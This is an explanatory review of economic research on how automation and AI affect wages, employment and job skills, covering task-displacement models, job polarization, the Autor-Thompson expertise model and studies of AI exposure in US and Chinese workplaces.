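In a hypothetical economy with two industries, labour's share of income has fallen by 30 percent in car manufacturing and by 5 percent in retail. One group earns 40 percent of its wages in car manufacturing and the rest in retail, and depends on routine jobs 1.2 times as much as the average worker in each industry. Its task displacement is 0.4 × 1.2 × 30 + 0.6 × 1.2 × 5 = 18 percent. Another group earns 10 percent of its wages in car manufacturing and the rest in retail, and depends on routine jobs 0.4 times as much as average, so its displacement is 0.1 × 0.4 × 30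 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 5 = 3 percent.

The actual calculation covers 49 industries and uses the jobs that each group held in 1980. Later moves between industries, which may be a response to falling pay, therefore do not affect a group's score. Occupations count as routine if they are in the top third on an index of routine content.

Labour's share can fall for many reasons, so the study also used a narrower version of D_i that counts only the part of the fall predicted from an industry's use of robots, specialised machinery and specialised software. This version is closer to the theory's definition of automation, but it still depends on a statistical association between the use of these technologies and the labour share.

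### How much of the change in pay?

Groups with more task displacement had much slower wage growth. Each additional 10 percentage points of displacement was associated with about 16 percent less wage growth between 1980 and 2016. At that rate, wages in the first group in the example would fall behind those in the second by about 24 percent. In the simplest regression, displacement alone accounted for about two thirds of the variation in wage growth between groups. Across the study's main estimates, it accounted for 50 to 70 percent.

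Groups that lost tasks could have lost pay for other reasons, and three of the controls are designed to rule out the most obvious ones. The first, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call industry shifters, is the change in each industry's share of the economy, weighted by the share of the group's wages that came from that industry. It accounts for groups that worked in shrinking industries. The second is the group's exposure to industries where labour's share fell, regardless of the jobs it did there, and the third is its dependence on routine jobs in any industry. The displacement measure multiplies these last two factors, so controlling for each separately shows whether the combination matters. For example, automation should have little effect on a typist in an industry that never automated, or on a manager in one that did.

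The negative link between displacement and pay remained after these controls, and it changed little with further controls for growing market power, the decline of trade unions, and investment in equipment and technology other than automation. This is stronger evidence than the 2003 study provided, because the theory now predicts the pay of particular groups, and displacement is calculated without using the wage changes.

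The 50 to 70 percent estimate covers only differences between group averages, not the rise in pay inequality among people of the same age, sex and education. Group membership also changes. Men who had not finished high school were far more common in 1980 than in 2016. If those who would once have been the better-paid members of this group now finish school, the group's average wage will fall even if nobody in it loses pay.

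A regression that compares groups also cannot measure how much automation changed pay overall, because it leaves out any gain that all groups share. Real wages fell for some groups, including men without a high school diploma, who earned about 15 percent less in 2016 than in 1980. To judge whether automation could cause such a fall, Acemoglu and Restrepo needed a model of the whole economy. Their model includes what they call ripple effects, in which displaced workers compete for other groups' tasks. With these effects included, automation still accounted for about half of the changes in pay between groups.

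The same model also shows how pay can change a lot even when productivity rises only a little. If machines take over a tenth of all tasks and do them 30 percent more cheaply, total costs fall by only about 3 percent, but pay can fall by far more for a group that mainly did those tasks. The predicted productivity gain depends on the assumed cost saving, which the study took from other research rather than its own data. In a separate study, Acemoglu and other colleagues applied the task model to individual workplaces and their use of machine learning.

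### The shrinking middle

If machines take over the tasks in the middle of the line and displaced workers move to both sides, employment should grow in the lowest-paid and highest-paid occupations. Autor calls this pattern employment polarization. It is separate evidence for the task model because it concerns the jobs people do rather than the pay of demographic groups.

In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs...* (2013), Autor and Dorn found that service occupations such as cleaning, catering and personal care grew from 9.9 percent of US working hours in 1980 to 12.9 percent in 2005. They then compared 722 local labour markets. Places that had specialised in routine work adopted computers faster and moved more of their workers without a college education into service jobs. Pay there also grew at both ends of the scale. Because the places had different mixes of work before computers spread,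 the comparison is more informative about the effect of computers than the national trend, although places with many offices or factories may also differ from others in other ways.

Goos, Manning and Salomons found a similar pattern in 16 Western European countries in *Explaining Job Polarization* (2014). Between 1993 and 2010, the share of employment in middle-paying occupations fell by about 9.3 percentage points, while the share in high-paying ones rose by 5.6 and in low-paying ones by 3.7. They concluded that the routine content of jobs mattered much more than firms moving work abroad.

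Both studies classify occupations by their average pay. In *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, Hunt and Nunn (2019) instead classified individual US workers by their real hourly wage, using fixed thresholds. They found that since 1973 the share of workers with middle wages had fallen, the share with high wages had grown strongly, and the share with low wages had shrunk slightly, which is inconsistent with polarization. In a summary for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, they argue that a worker's pay is only weakly linked to the average pay in their occupation.

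This objection weakens the task model less than it weakens the claim that workers are splitting into high earners and low earners. With fixed pay thresholds, general wage growth moves people out of the bottom group and into the top one even if everyone keeps the same job. The model also does not require displaced workers to end up in the lowest-paid jobs, since some may move into more complex work.

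Their objection about timing is more serious. Statisticians periodically revise occupational categories, and a job that moves from one category to another can look like a change in employment. After accounting for these revisions, Hunt and Nunn found that the share of employment in low-wage occupations rose only between 2002 and 2012. They conclude that computers and automation cannot explain both this growth and the rise in wage inequality, much of which came earlier.

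An earlier paper, *Job Polarization in the U.S.*, reached a similar result for the preceding decades. It made the occupation codes consistent in two alternative ways, and with both, changes in employment in the 1990s looked much like those in the 1980s. The task model's answer to Card and DiNardo depended partly on computers reducing middle-wage employment in the 1990s in a way they had not before, so this result weakens it.

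Changes in the US occupation codes make polarization in the United States weaker evidence for the model than it seemed in 2013, at least for the growth of low-paid work before 2000. This problem does not extend to the European figures, which do not depend on the US codes, or to the 2022 wage regressions, which do not assume that low-paid occupations grew. Autor and Dorn's comparison between places is also less vulnerable to code changes than a national trend is, because the changes affect every place. They could still distort the comparison if the reclassified jobs were concentrated in places with a lot of routine work.

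### Do changes in jobs explain changes in wages?

In *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013), Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt accepted that middle-paying occupations had shrunk, but denied that this explained wage inequality. These occupations had been losing employment share since the 1950s, while the trend in inequality differed greatly from one period to another. In the 2000s, high-paying occupations stopped expanding, yet the gap between the highest earners and middle earners kept growing. Employment gains or losses in an occupation also did not reliably predict changes in its pay.

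*Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) argues that demand for cleaners and kitchen staff can rise without raising their pay, because displaced workers can learn these jobs quickly and compete for them. Professional work takes years to learn, so when demand for it rises, supply responds slowly and pay goes up. The reasoning is sound, but it makes the theory harder to test, since both rising and stagnant pay in low-paid jobs can fit the theory.

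Following individual workers is a better test of how automation affected pay than comparing the average wages of occupations, which can hide individual losses. In some routine occupations, the average wage rose because automation left the more expert tasks. Cortes (2016), in *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?*, used a US survey that interviews the same people over many years. Workers who stayed in routine jobs had slower wage growth than those who stayed in other kinds of work, and in the long run they also did worse than those who left routine jobs. The comparison does not give the exact loss from automation, because people who switch jobs may differ from those who stay, but it is evidence against the claim that the decline of routine work had no connection with pay.

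Beaudry, Green and Sand argued in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2016) that US demand for cognitive work stopped growing around 2000, even though the number of graduates kept rising. Graduates then took jobs that had gone to people with less education, who in turn moved into lower-paid work or stopped working. On this account, low-paid occupations can grow because demand for cognitive work is weak, without any new automation of middle-paid jobs. That would fit the timing that Hunt and Nunn found.

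Beaudry and colleagues think that firms needed many skilled people while they were building their computer systems, and fewer once the systems were built. Autor attributes the lower demand to the collapse of the technology investment boom in 2000. He points out that if software had suddenly become able to replace professionals, firms should have bought more of it, but investment in computers and software fell as a share of the economy. This is good evidence against a sudden wave of automation in professional work, but it does not refute Beaudry and colleagues, because firms that have finished building their computer systems would also invest less.

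## Accounting clerks and inventory clerks: which part of the job was automated

Over the past four decades, routine occupations have mostly lost workers, but their pay has often risen. If automation had only reduced the demand for routine work, pay should have fallen too. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson argue that the tasks that remained after automation explain this pattern, and they illustrate the argument with two occupations.

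Accounting clerks used to record transactions, reconcile bank statements and compile tables. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and computed prices. Computers took over much of this work in both occupations, with opposite results.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks, real hourly wage | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
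| Inventory clerks, number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, real hourly wage | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned almost 50 percent more than inventory clerks. Across US occupations over roughly the same period, real wages grew about 20 percent and employment 49 percent, according to *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2024).

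In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) attribute the difference between the two occupations to the tasks that computers could not do. Accounting clerks still had to solve problems and make decisions that require training, while inventory clerks were left with counting, weighing and shelving. Inventory work, they write, became "more accessible but less lucrative".

### The hardest remaining task

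The model ranks expert tasks from 0 to 1 by how much expertise they require. A worker can do every task up to their own level and none above it, and workers are spread evenly along the scale. Every job also includes generic tasks, such as greeting customers, which anyone can do but machines cannot. Each worker must do all the tasks in their job that aren't done by machines.

Suppose a job has three expert tasks, at levels 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

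| Tasks that machines do | Average level of the remaining expert tasks | Hardest remaining task | Workers who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The easiest (0.2) | 0.65 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The hardest (0.8) | 0.35 | 0.5 | 50% |
| All three | – | Generic | 100% |

When a machine does the easiest task, workers spend their time on the harder ones and produce more. No one new qualifies for the job, so their pay rises. When a machine does the hardest task, workers also produce more, but many more people qualify, and their entry pushes pay down. Acemoglu and Autor's model cannot produce this result because it assigns each task separately, so nobody has to master a whole job.

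In the full version of the model, machines take over expert tasks in order of difficulty, starting with the easiest. Each advance raises pay in every occupation that still has an expert task machines can't do. These raises can continue for years, but once machines can do an occupation's last expert task, its pay immediately drops to the level of jobs that anyone can do, and its employment jumps.

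The model explains the accounting clerks' higher pay better than their falling numbers. In the second row of the table, the average level of expertise has risen, but the share of workers who qualify is still 20 percent. Likewise, in the full model, an occupation that retains some expert tasks has the same number of workers as before. Its employment falls only relative to occupations that have just opened up to everyone. The loss of a third of all accounting clerks needs further explanation. Perhaps many of them had done only the simpler tasks, contrary to the model's assumption that everyone does the whole job. Or perhaps each clerk became so productive that firms needed fewer, which the model rules out by assumption.

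### Measuring expertise from words

No survey records how much expertise each task requires, so Autor and Thompson infer it from the words in official task descriptions. Specialists coin words for ideas they often need and other people rarely use. Economists say "elasticity" where a layperson would need a sentence. Such words are rare in ordinary writing and appear mostly in one subject. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing on law, medicine and literature, so it is a poor sign of specialised knowledge.

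The calculation has four steps:

1. They look up each word in a 1995 guide to word frequency, based on 60,000 samples of text that American students read. The guide's index is 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4), where U is the word's frequency per million words, adjusted for how evenly it is spread across subjects. They subtract the index from 100, so that rarer words score higher. "Color" scores 39 and "luminance", which is about a thousand times rarer, scores 69.5.
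2. They adjust extreme scores with a list of 3,000 words that American fourth-graders, aged nine or ten, know. "Mop" is rare in print, for example, but hardly a specialist term.
3. They average the scores of the words in each task description, leaving out words such as "the" and "of".
4. They average the tasks in each occupation and rescale the results so that the mean in 1980 is zero and the standard deviation is one.

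Higher scores predict higher pay. An occupation that scored one standard deviation above another paid about 18 percent more in 1980 and 36 percent more in 2018. Among occupations whose workers had similar levels of education, the gaps were about 14 and 18 percent.

To find out which tasks had changed, Autor and Thompson compared the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with the 2018 edition of O*NET, the database that replaced it. The two sources rarely describe a task in the same words, so Autor and Thompson used an OpenAI language model to convert each description into 1,536 numbers, which are similar for descriptions with similar meanings. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. They set the cutoff for a close match after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

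File clerks no longer operate a keypunch to enter data on cards. The tasks they lost had an average expertise score of −1.55, compared with 0.22 for the whole job, so losing them raised the average by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only removed and added tasks count towards the change in an occupation's expertise, because otherwise new wording for an old task could look like a change in the work.

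### More expertise or more tasks

An occupation that loses simple tasks becomes more expert, but it also has fewer tasks, which in the older task models reduces demand for its workers. Across 303 occupations, changes in expertise and changes in the number of tasks were only weakly related, so Autor and Thompson could estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant. The table shows the associated changes between 1980 and 2018 in log points (roughly percent), with standard errors in parentheses.

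| | Hourly wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8 (0.5) | −5.1 (2.0) |
| Number of tasks grows by 10 percent | +3.3 (1.2) | +14.3 (5.2) |

Adding tasks to an occupation acts like higher demand for its workers, and requiring more expertise acts like a smaller supply of qualified workers. Pay changed with expertise as predicted, whether the change came from removing tasks or adding new ones. For employment, only the effect of removed tasks is clear, because the estimate for added tasks is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

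However, changes in expertise alone explain only about 4 percent of the variation in wage growth across occupations and 2 percent of the variation in employment growth. At the estimated rate, expertise would have to rise by about 0.8 standard deviations to explain how much faster than average accounting clerks' wages grew. It would have to fall by about 1.8 standard deviations, roughly the difference in expertise between electricians and miners, to explain how far inventory clerks' wage growth fell below average. Errors in the word scores probably make the estimated effect too small, but the size of the required fall suggests that other forces also held down inventory clerks' pay.

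### Were routine tasks responsible?

These correlations do not show that automation caused the changes in expertise. For a more direct test, Autor and Thompson had the language model GPT-4.1 classify every task as routine or not. They checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 89. Routine tasks made up half of all tasks in 1977 and two thirds of the tasks that later disappeared. They then calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. Because this prediction uses only the 1977 descriptions, later changes in pay cannot have influenced it.

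Relative pay rose in occupations that the calculation predicted would require more expertise, and fell in those it predicted would require less. The proposed explanation is that routine work was the simple part of some jobs and the expert part of others, so automating it raised relative pay in the first group and lowered it in the second.

The test still cannot rule out other causes. The return to expertise nearly doubled over the period, so pay might have risen in jobs with highly expert non-routine tasks even if those jobs had kept all their routine work. The estimates compare occupations within 12 broad groups, which removes only some of these differences.

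The employment result is more fragile. Across all 300 occupations in the sample, predicted gains in expertise had almost no relationship with employment (coefficient −0.016, standard error 0.040). The negative relationship that the model predicts appears only after Autor and Thompson exclude four occupations that shrank dramatically, including telephone operators and textile machine operators (−0.163, standard error 0.041). They argue that these cases violate the model's assumption that every job contains generic tasks that machines cannot do. The sample also leaves out typists, bank tellers and mail carriers, because GPT-4.1 classified all of their tasks as routine, leaving none to score. The finding therefore applies to jobs in which a substantial part of the work survived automation.

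### Rare words and scarce workers

Median annual earnings are $36,370 for crossing guards, a job almost anyone can do, and $137,380 for air traffic controllers, a job few people can do. In their 2024 lecture, Autor and Thompson use this contrast to show that expertise earns a premium only if it is scarce and serves a purpose that people will pay for. Rare words in a job description are at best indirect evidence that expertise meets either condition. If colleges trained twice as many radiographers, the skill would become less scarce, but the job description would stay the same.

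Individual expertise scores can be far off. Putting inspection stickers on cars scores 2.42, while creating or modifying web-based bioinformatics tools scores 0.27, probably because a 1995 word-frequency guide does not include "bioinformatics". File clerks' new task of entering data into computer systems scores −4.79 because its description consists of everyday words such as "file" and "number". Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. Among managers, higher scores go with lower pay, because descriptions of executive work are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

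Averaging over many tasks reduces these errors. The link with pay also does not depend on one formula, since a simpler measure they used in the lecture, the share of words in a description that are not on the fourth-graders' list, predicted pay at least as well. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to differences across hundreds of occupations, but a poor guide to the value of any single task.

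### What else changed for the clerks

Most accounting clerks were women, and women's pay was rising across the economy. By Autor and Thompson's figures, the average woman's real hourly wage grew by about 40 percent between 1980 and 2018, as did the average accounting clerk's. Much of this growth reflects women's rising education and moves into better jobs. Women with some college education but no four-year degree saw an increase of about 20 percent. Accounting clerks' wages still grew more than those of most women with similar schooling, but their advantage was much smaller than the comparison with inventory clerks suggests.

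Most inventory clerks were men, and the real pay of men with only a high school education fell by about 7 percent over the same period. Factory workers who lost their jobs may also have moved into stockrooms, which would raise employment and lower pay there even if the work had not become easier. The growth of large warehouses and online retail probably raised demand for inventory clerks, which can help explain why there are more of them but not why they earn less.

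The figures also don't show whether the accounting clerks who stayed got raises or the lower-paid ones left. Autor and Thompson tried to separate these explanations across all occupations and found signs of both, but their estimates were too imprecise to show how much each contributed.

### When AI takes the expert part

If AI takes over the most expert tasks in a job and leaves simpler ones to people, the model predicts that more people will do the job and that those already in it will earn less. Taxi driving is an example from before the current wave of AI. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson explains that taxi drivers used to be set apart by their detailed knowledge of local streets, which satellite navigation made unnecessary. According to the 2024 lecture, the number of drivers has grown by 249 percent since 1980. Their real pay rose by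 16 percent, so it fell only relative to other occupations. Ride-hailing apps such as Uber also contributed to these changes by making it easier to find passengers and, in many places, to work without a taxi licence.

In proofreading, by contrast, employment fell by 60 percent and real pay rose by 44 percent as the job lost tasks such as placing a proof and its original side by side on a reading board. Spell-checking has since become a minor part of the work. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*, Autor describes proofreading today as "helping people write". AI can now do that too, so the task that made proofreaders scarce may be automated next.

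Autor and Thompson say that their framework applies to AI as well as to earlier software, but describe their evidence as "illustrative rather than definitive". The reasoning about the hardest remaining task carries over to AI. The estimates are less likely to, because they come mostly from the loss of routine tasks, and AI can also do non-routine ones. AI may also leave people with too little to do for the model to apply. In that case, telephone operators, whose numbers collapsed, are a better guide than inventory clerks.

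The pace may differ too. Thompson suggests that firms can shrink an occupation gradually by not replacing people who leave, as many firms could over the four decades in the data. AI is spreading much faster. In Conversable Economist's *AI and Jobs Interview with David Autor* (2026), Autor estimates that at least half of workers already use AI in their jobs.

Easier entry into an occupation hurts the people already in it but helps those it used to exclude. In a 2024 paper, Autor argues that AI could let more people do work now reserved for doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors, by combining formal rules with knowledge drawn from experience to support their decisions. If this happened widely, it could help rebuild the middle-skill jobs that automation and trade have eroded. He presents this as "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

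The argument depends on how much expertise AI leaves to people. Autor has in mind workers with "complementary knowledge", such as a nurse who could take on some of a doctor's decisions with AI's help. This matches the third row of the invented example, where a machine does the hardest task and half of all workers qualify instead of a fifth. The newcomers can earn more than before because the job still requires something the other half cannot do. If AI becomes able to do the nurse's part too, the job moves to the last row, and its pay falls to that of work anyone can do.

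The outcome also depends on demand. If cheaper medical advice leads people to seek much more of it, there will be work for both doctors and nurses. If not, nurses will mostly take work from doctors, and the total number of well-paid jobs may not grow. The theory also does not establish that AI helps less experienced workers most. Researchers have tested that claim separately in call centres and other workplaces.

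## US workplaces exposed to machine learning, 2010 to 2018

The tests so far concern computers and machines that follow explicit rules. During the 2010s firms also began to use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions. The OECD's *How is AI changing the way workers perform their jobs* describes an insurer whose sales agents used to check a random selection of customer files for problems. With an AI tool that predicts which customers are likely to complain, the agents can spend less time on files and more with customers.

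Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, carried out the first large test of the task model on AI. They examined whether US workplaces with many tasks suited to AI went on to hire fewer people for jobs that do not involve building AI. Their data end in 2018, before large language models came into use, so the results cover tools for recognition and prediction but not for generating text.

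### When a workplace hires more after automating

The theory looks at a single establishment, meaning one firm's operations in one area, and takes wages as given. AI becomes good enough to replace people in some of the establishment's tasks. The number of workers in non-AI jobs then changes by

d ln ℓ = (−1 + (ε·ρ − 1)·π) × exposure

- d ln ℓ is the proportional change in non-AI employment
- exposure is the share of the establishment's work that AI can now do profitably
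- π is the average cost saving on that work, as a share of what it cost before
- ρ is the pass-through of costs to prices, or the percentage by which the price falls when costs fall by one percent
- ε is the percentage by which sales grow when the establishment cuts its price by one percent

Suppose exposure is 0.2, π is 0.3, ρ is 1 and ε is 3. AI takes over a fifth of the work, so the displacement effect alone reduces employment by 20 percent. The cost of each unit of output falls by 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent, and the price falls by the same amount. Sales then grow by 18 percent. Because each unit costs 6 percent less to make, total spending on production grows by only 12 percent. In this model the remaining tasks keep a fixed share of that spending, so employment in them adds 12 percent, and the net effect is a fall of 8 percent. (The percentages are approximations that work best for small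 changes.)

Employment grows only if (ε·ρ − 1)·π is greater than 1. The published article gives this threshold as −1, evidently a slip, since it contradicts the formula. In the example, cost savings would have to exceed 50 percent for employment to grow. Pass-through matters as much as the saving. If the price falls by only half a percent for each percent saved, employment falls by 17 percent and would not grow even if the machine were free.

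A workplace wins many of its new customers from competitors, so ε is usually larger for one workplace than for its whole industry. AI can therefore raise employment at the workplaces that use it without raising total employment in the industry.

The formula leaves out AI that helps people do their tasks better, which could also lead exposed workplaces to hire more. A rise in hiring could therefore come from either this complementarity or large cost savings in automated tasks. A fall is easier to interpret because it suggests that both effects were small compared with displacement.

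### Finding AI in job postings

Little information existed on which US workplaces used AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked for vacancies for the specialists who run it. They used almost all US job vacancies posted online in 2007 and from 2010 to October 2018, which the company Burning Glass had collected from about 40,000 job boards and company websites. They classed a vacancy as an AI vacancy if it asked for any of 33 skills, such as speech recognition, neural networks or machine translation. AI vacancies grew quickly from about 2015.

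The study focused on workers at firms that use AI, so it left out the information sector and professional and business services, where many firms sell AI or build it into other companies' operations. Hiring in those sectors would partly reflect demand for people who make AI. The drawback is that this also excludes law and accounting firms, which do a lot of work that AI might change.

Hiring AI specialists was a reasonable sign of AI use in the 2010s, when firms often had to build and train their own models, although it missed firms that bought AI services. It would be a poor measure now, because a company can give its staff a chatbot without hiring specialists.

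### Three indices that disagree

The study measured exposure using three existing indices, all from before generative AI, that identify jobs with tasks suited to AI.

| Index | How it scores occupations | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Online workers rated how relevant nine uses of AI, such as image recognition, are to 52 abilities that jobs require | Managers, professionals, office staff | Service, production and construction workers |
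| Webb | Overlap between the text of AI patents and descriptions of jobs | Many well-paid occupations | Office and sales staff |
| Suitability for machine learning (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock) | Online workers rated job tasks against a list of 23 criteria | Office and sales staff | Professionals, most manual workers |

The indices disagree because they measure different things. The Felten index scores jobs by the abilities they require, so a job that relies on reading and reasoning scores high even if AI cannot do any of its tasks from start to finish. Webb's index reflects what inventors have tried to patent. The suitability index includes tasks that machine learning could not yet do but might do in the near future.

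Office and sales jobs, for example, score high for suitability but very low on Webb's AI index. They score high on Webb's separate index for ordinary software. Their AI scores may be low because inventors had less need of AI for work that conventional programs could already do.

The indices rank occupations and do not directly measure the share of tasks in the formula. Acemoglu and colleagues averaged the scores over the jobs that each establishment advertised in 2010–12. The regressions can therefore test the sign of the bracket in the formula, but they cannot measure the cost savings or the response of customers.

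### What happened in exposed workplaces

The main comparison looks at how job postings changed at about a million establishments between 2010–12 and 2016–18. The table shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more exposure, roughly the gap in exposure between finance and mining. Except in the last row, it compares establishments in the same industry and local area whose firms are of similar size. Standard errors are in parentheses.

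| | Felten | Webb | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vacancies (percent) | +9.2 (1.2) | +3.2 (0.8) | −2.2 (1.0) |
| Skills dropped per vacancy | 0.97 (0.07) | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.32 (0.07) |
| Skills added per vacancy | 0.58 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.08) | 0.19 (0.09) |
| Non-AI vacancies (percent) | −11.9 (4.1) | −6.7 (3.0) | +2.1 (2.9) |
| Non-AI vacancies, comparing establishments of the same firm (percent) | −4.8 (1.4) | −2.2 (0.9) | +1.0 (1.2) |

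The first row shows whether exposed workplaces adopted more AI. With the Felten index they did in every version of the test, by between 9 and 17 percent. The link with Webb's index almost disappears after also controlling for how many sales and office jobs an establishment had, and the suitability index gives inconsistent results. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore put more weight on the first two indices. This is sensible, since an index that does not predict where firms use AI is weak evidence of AI's effects there. But the conclusions about hiring then depend heavily on the Felten index.

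Even that index accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in the growth of AI vacancies. Most AI hiring must have had other causes, such as new products, and the study provides little evidence about the effects of AI adopted for those reasons.

The direction of the vacancy results is also more reliable than the percentages. Many establishments had no AI vacancies at first, and percentage growth from zero is undefined. The study therefore replaced the logarithm with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which treats a rise from no vacancies to one as growth of about 88 percent. Green (2024) warns in *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market*, a later study for the OECD that uses the same method, that it can produce artificially large estimates.

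### Which skills changed

Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the share of each establishment's non-AI vacancies that listed each skill in 2010 and in 2018. They added up the declines to get the skills dropped per vacancy, and the increases to get the skills added. If 60 percent of an establishment's vacancies listed bookkeeping in 2010 and 20 percent did in 2018, bookkeeping contributes 0.4 to the skills dropped. The average establishment dropped 4.7 skills per vacancy and added 6.3. Compared with these averages, the extra changes in exposed workplaces are noticeable but not dramatic.

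By all three indices, exposed workplaces changed their skill requirements more. The difference in dropped skills remains when establishments of the same firm are compared, but the difference in added skills disappears. Firms may have introduced the new skills everywhere, or at headquarters, rather than specifically in the workplaces where AI took over tasks.

Burning Glass sorts skills into 28 families. Engineering, analysis, marketing, finance and information technology had both the largest losses and the largest gains. An exposed workplace might have dropped some financial skills while adding others, so the result does not show that finance as a whole was either complementary to AI or substitutable by it. The study reports changes by family but does not identify which particular skills replaced others.

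The measure also does not distinguish changes in the skills a job requires from changes in which jobs a workplace advertises. If a workplace advertised for a bookkeeper in 2010 and a marketing manager in 2018, most of the skills it listed would change, even if both jobs had stayed the same. The task model predicts both kinds of change, but only the first would show that AI altered the content of existing jobs.

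### Fewer vacancies for everyone else

The fall in non-AI vacancies is the study's most important result, since the theory allowed for either a fall or a rise. With the Felten index, the fall appears in every version of the test. The estimate is smaller without establishments that had stopped posting by 2016–18, which may have closed or just disappeared from the data, and smaller still within firms. With Webb's index, the fall disappears in the most demanding version, and with the suitability index there is no consistent fall.

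The timing of the drop in hiring supports the view that AI caused it. In the Felten estimates without controls, hiring at exposed establishments was only 1.9 percent lower in the first half of the period (standard error 4.8), before the surge in AI vacancies, and 11.9 percent lower in the second half (standard error 3.8). With Webb's index, however, hiring was already 7.5 percent lower in the first half (standard error 3.4), when firms were hiring few AI specialists. Ordinary software does not seem to explain the results, since adding Webb's software index to the regressions changed the Felten estimates very little.

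Fewer vacancies do not necessarily mean fewer workers, so Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the effect on employment by assuming that 40 percent of workers leave each year. Under that assumption, a one standard deviation increase in exposure was associated with 7.2 percent lower non-AI employment by 2018, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero (standard error 4.7).

They also roughly estimated that the AI use explained by their exposure measure had reduced hiring by about 1 percent in finance and slightly less in manufacturing. These reductions are far smaller than the figures in the table suggest, because those figures compare workplaces with very different exposure and do not measure the total loss of jobs.

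### No clear effect on occupations or industries

Acemoglu and colleagues found no pattern of falling employment or pay in the occupations and industries most exposed to AI, where one or the other should have fallen if AI was replacing people on a large scale. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with a change of −0.05 percentage points a year in an industry's local employment growth (standard error 0.08) and +0.51 percentage points a year in an occupation's employment growth (standard error 0.35). Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

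The estimated relationship between AI exposure and wage growth is close to zero with Webb's index and the suitability index. With the Felten index, wages in more exposed occupations grew by 0.17 points a year less between 2010 and 2018, with a standard error of 0.06. That would normally count as statistically significant, although the article reports no effect on wages. It may be a chance result, since the same table contains 27 estimates, but the Felten index is also the one that best predicts AI hiring.

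The simplest explanation for the lack of wider effects is that few firms used AI. According to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026), McElheran and colleagues found that fewer than 6 percent of US firms used any AI-related technology in 2018. The industry data also end in 2016, so they miss most of the surge. Customers and workers may also have moved from exposed workplaces to others, which would reduce hiring at some workplaces without changing the total.

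The study therefore offers moderate evidence that machine learning displaced some tasks in exposed workplaces, but almost no evidence about what would happen to pay or total employment if most firms used AI.

### Firms that invested in AI grew

Studies of firms that adopted AI report more positive results. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measured US firms' investment in AI from 2010 to 2018 by looking for AI skills in employees' résumés and in job postings. According to the review *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), they found that firms investing in AI grew faster, mainly by developing new products, with the growth concentrated among larger firms. Columbia Business School's *Hiring Boost* (2020), a press release about an early version of the paper, reports gains in sales, market share and employment.

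Acemoglu and colleagues found that establishments more exposed to AI hired fewer people for non-AI jobs, but that establishments that did more AI hiring also hired more people for other jobs.

Successful firms are more likely to adopt AI. The early version of Babina and colleagues' study found that AI investment was higher in firms that already had more cash, higher markups and more research spending. Such firms might have grown without it. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* cites French evidence from Calvino and Fontanelli, who concluded that AI users are more productive mostly because productive firms choose to use AI, except where firms develop it themselves. Exposure avoids part of this problem because it depends on the jobs a workplace had before AI spread.

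Firms use AI for different purposes. A retailer that uses machine learning to check invoices needs fewer clerks, while one that uses it to offer a new service may need more staff of every kind. Exposure captures the first use, because it measures tasks that people already do. Observed investment includes both. Morse and Nain studied firms whose innovations build on AI and found that employment rose, mainly because output grew and not because of automation. They also use AI research in federal and university laboratories as an outside influence on firms, which partly addresses the problem that growing firms adopt more AI.

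A French study summarised in *From the firm- to the application-level* separates seven uses of AI. Between 2018 and 2020, firms that adopted AI had higher employment and sales overall. The effects were positive for AI in computer security and slightly negative for AI in administrative processes. The task model fits this pattern better than a general claim that AI creates or destroys jobs, since people already did most administrative work. Selection may affect these estimates too.

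### Longer lists of skills in China

Chen, Sun and Yuan (*Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, 2026) studied how AI affects the skills that firms ask for, using 14 million job postings by Chinese listed companies and their subsidiaries from 2018 to 2022. They measured each firm's AI capability by its stock of AI patents, with each patent's value falling by 15 percent a year. This measures the ability to develop AI, so many of these firms resemble the AI producers that the US study excluded.

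They then trained a language-processing model to match each sentence in a posting to a European list of 13,939 skills. The model can recognise skills that an employer only implies. For example, a posting that requires publications in international journals implies a need for English and academic writing. For each occupation, they distinguished between the skills that official 2018 descriptions associated with it and all other skills.

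As a firm's AI capability grew, its job postings listed more skills of both kinds. They also listed more skills that were missing from the occupation's 2018 description but appeared in the 2022 revision. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI helps firms anticipate how jobs will change.

Chen and colleagues argue that skill lists grew longer largely because AI helped employers understand and describe the jobs they already had, rather than because jobs had become more demanding. They show that firms with more AI capability described the same job more consistently and used fewer vague phrases such as "familiar with". If they are right, a skill can appear in a posting for the first time even though workers have needed it for years.

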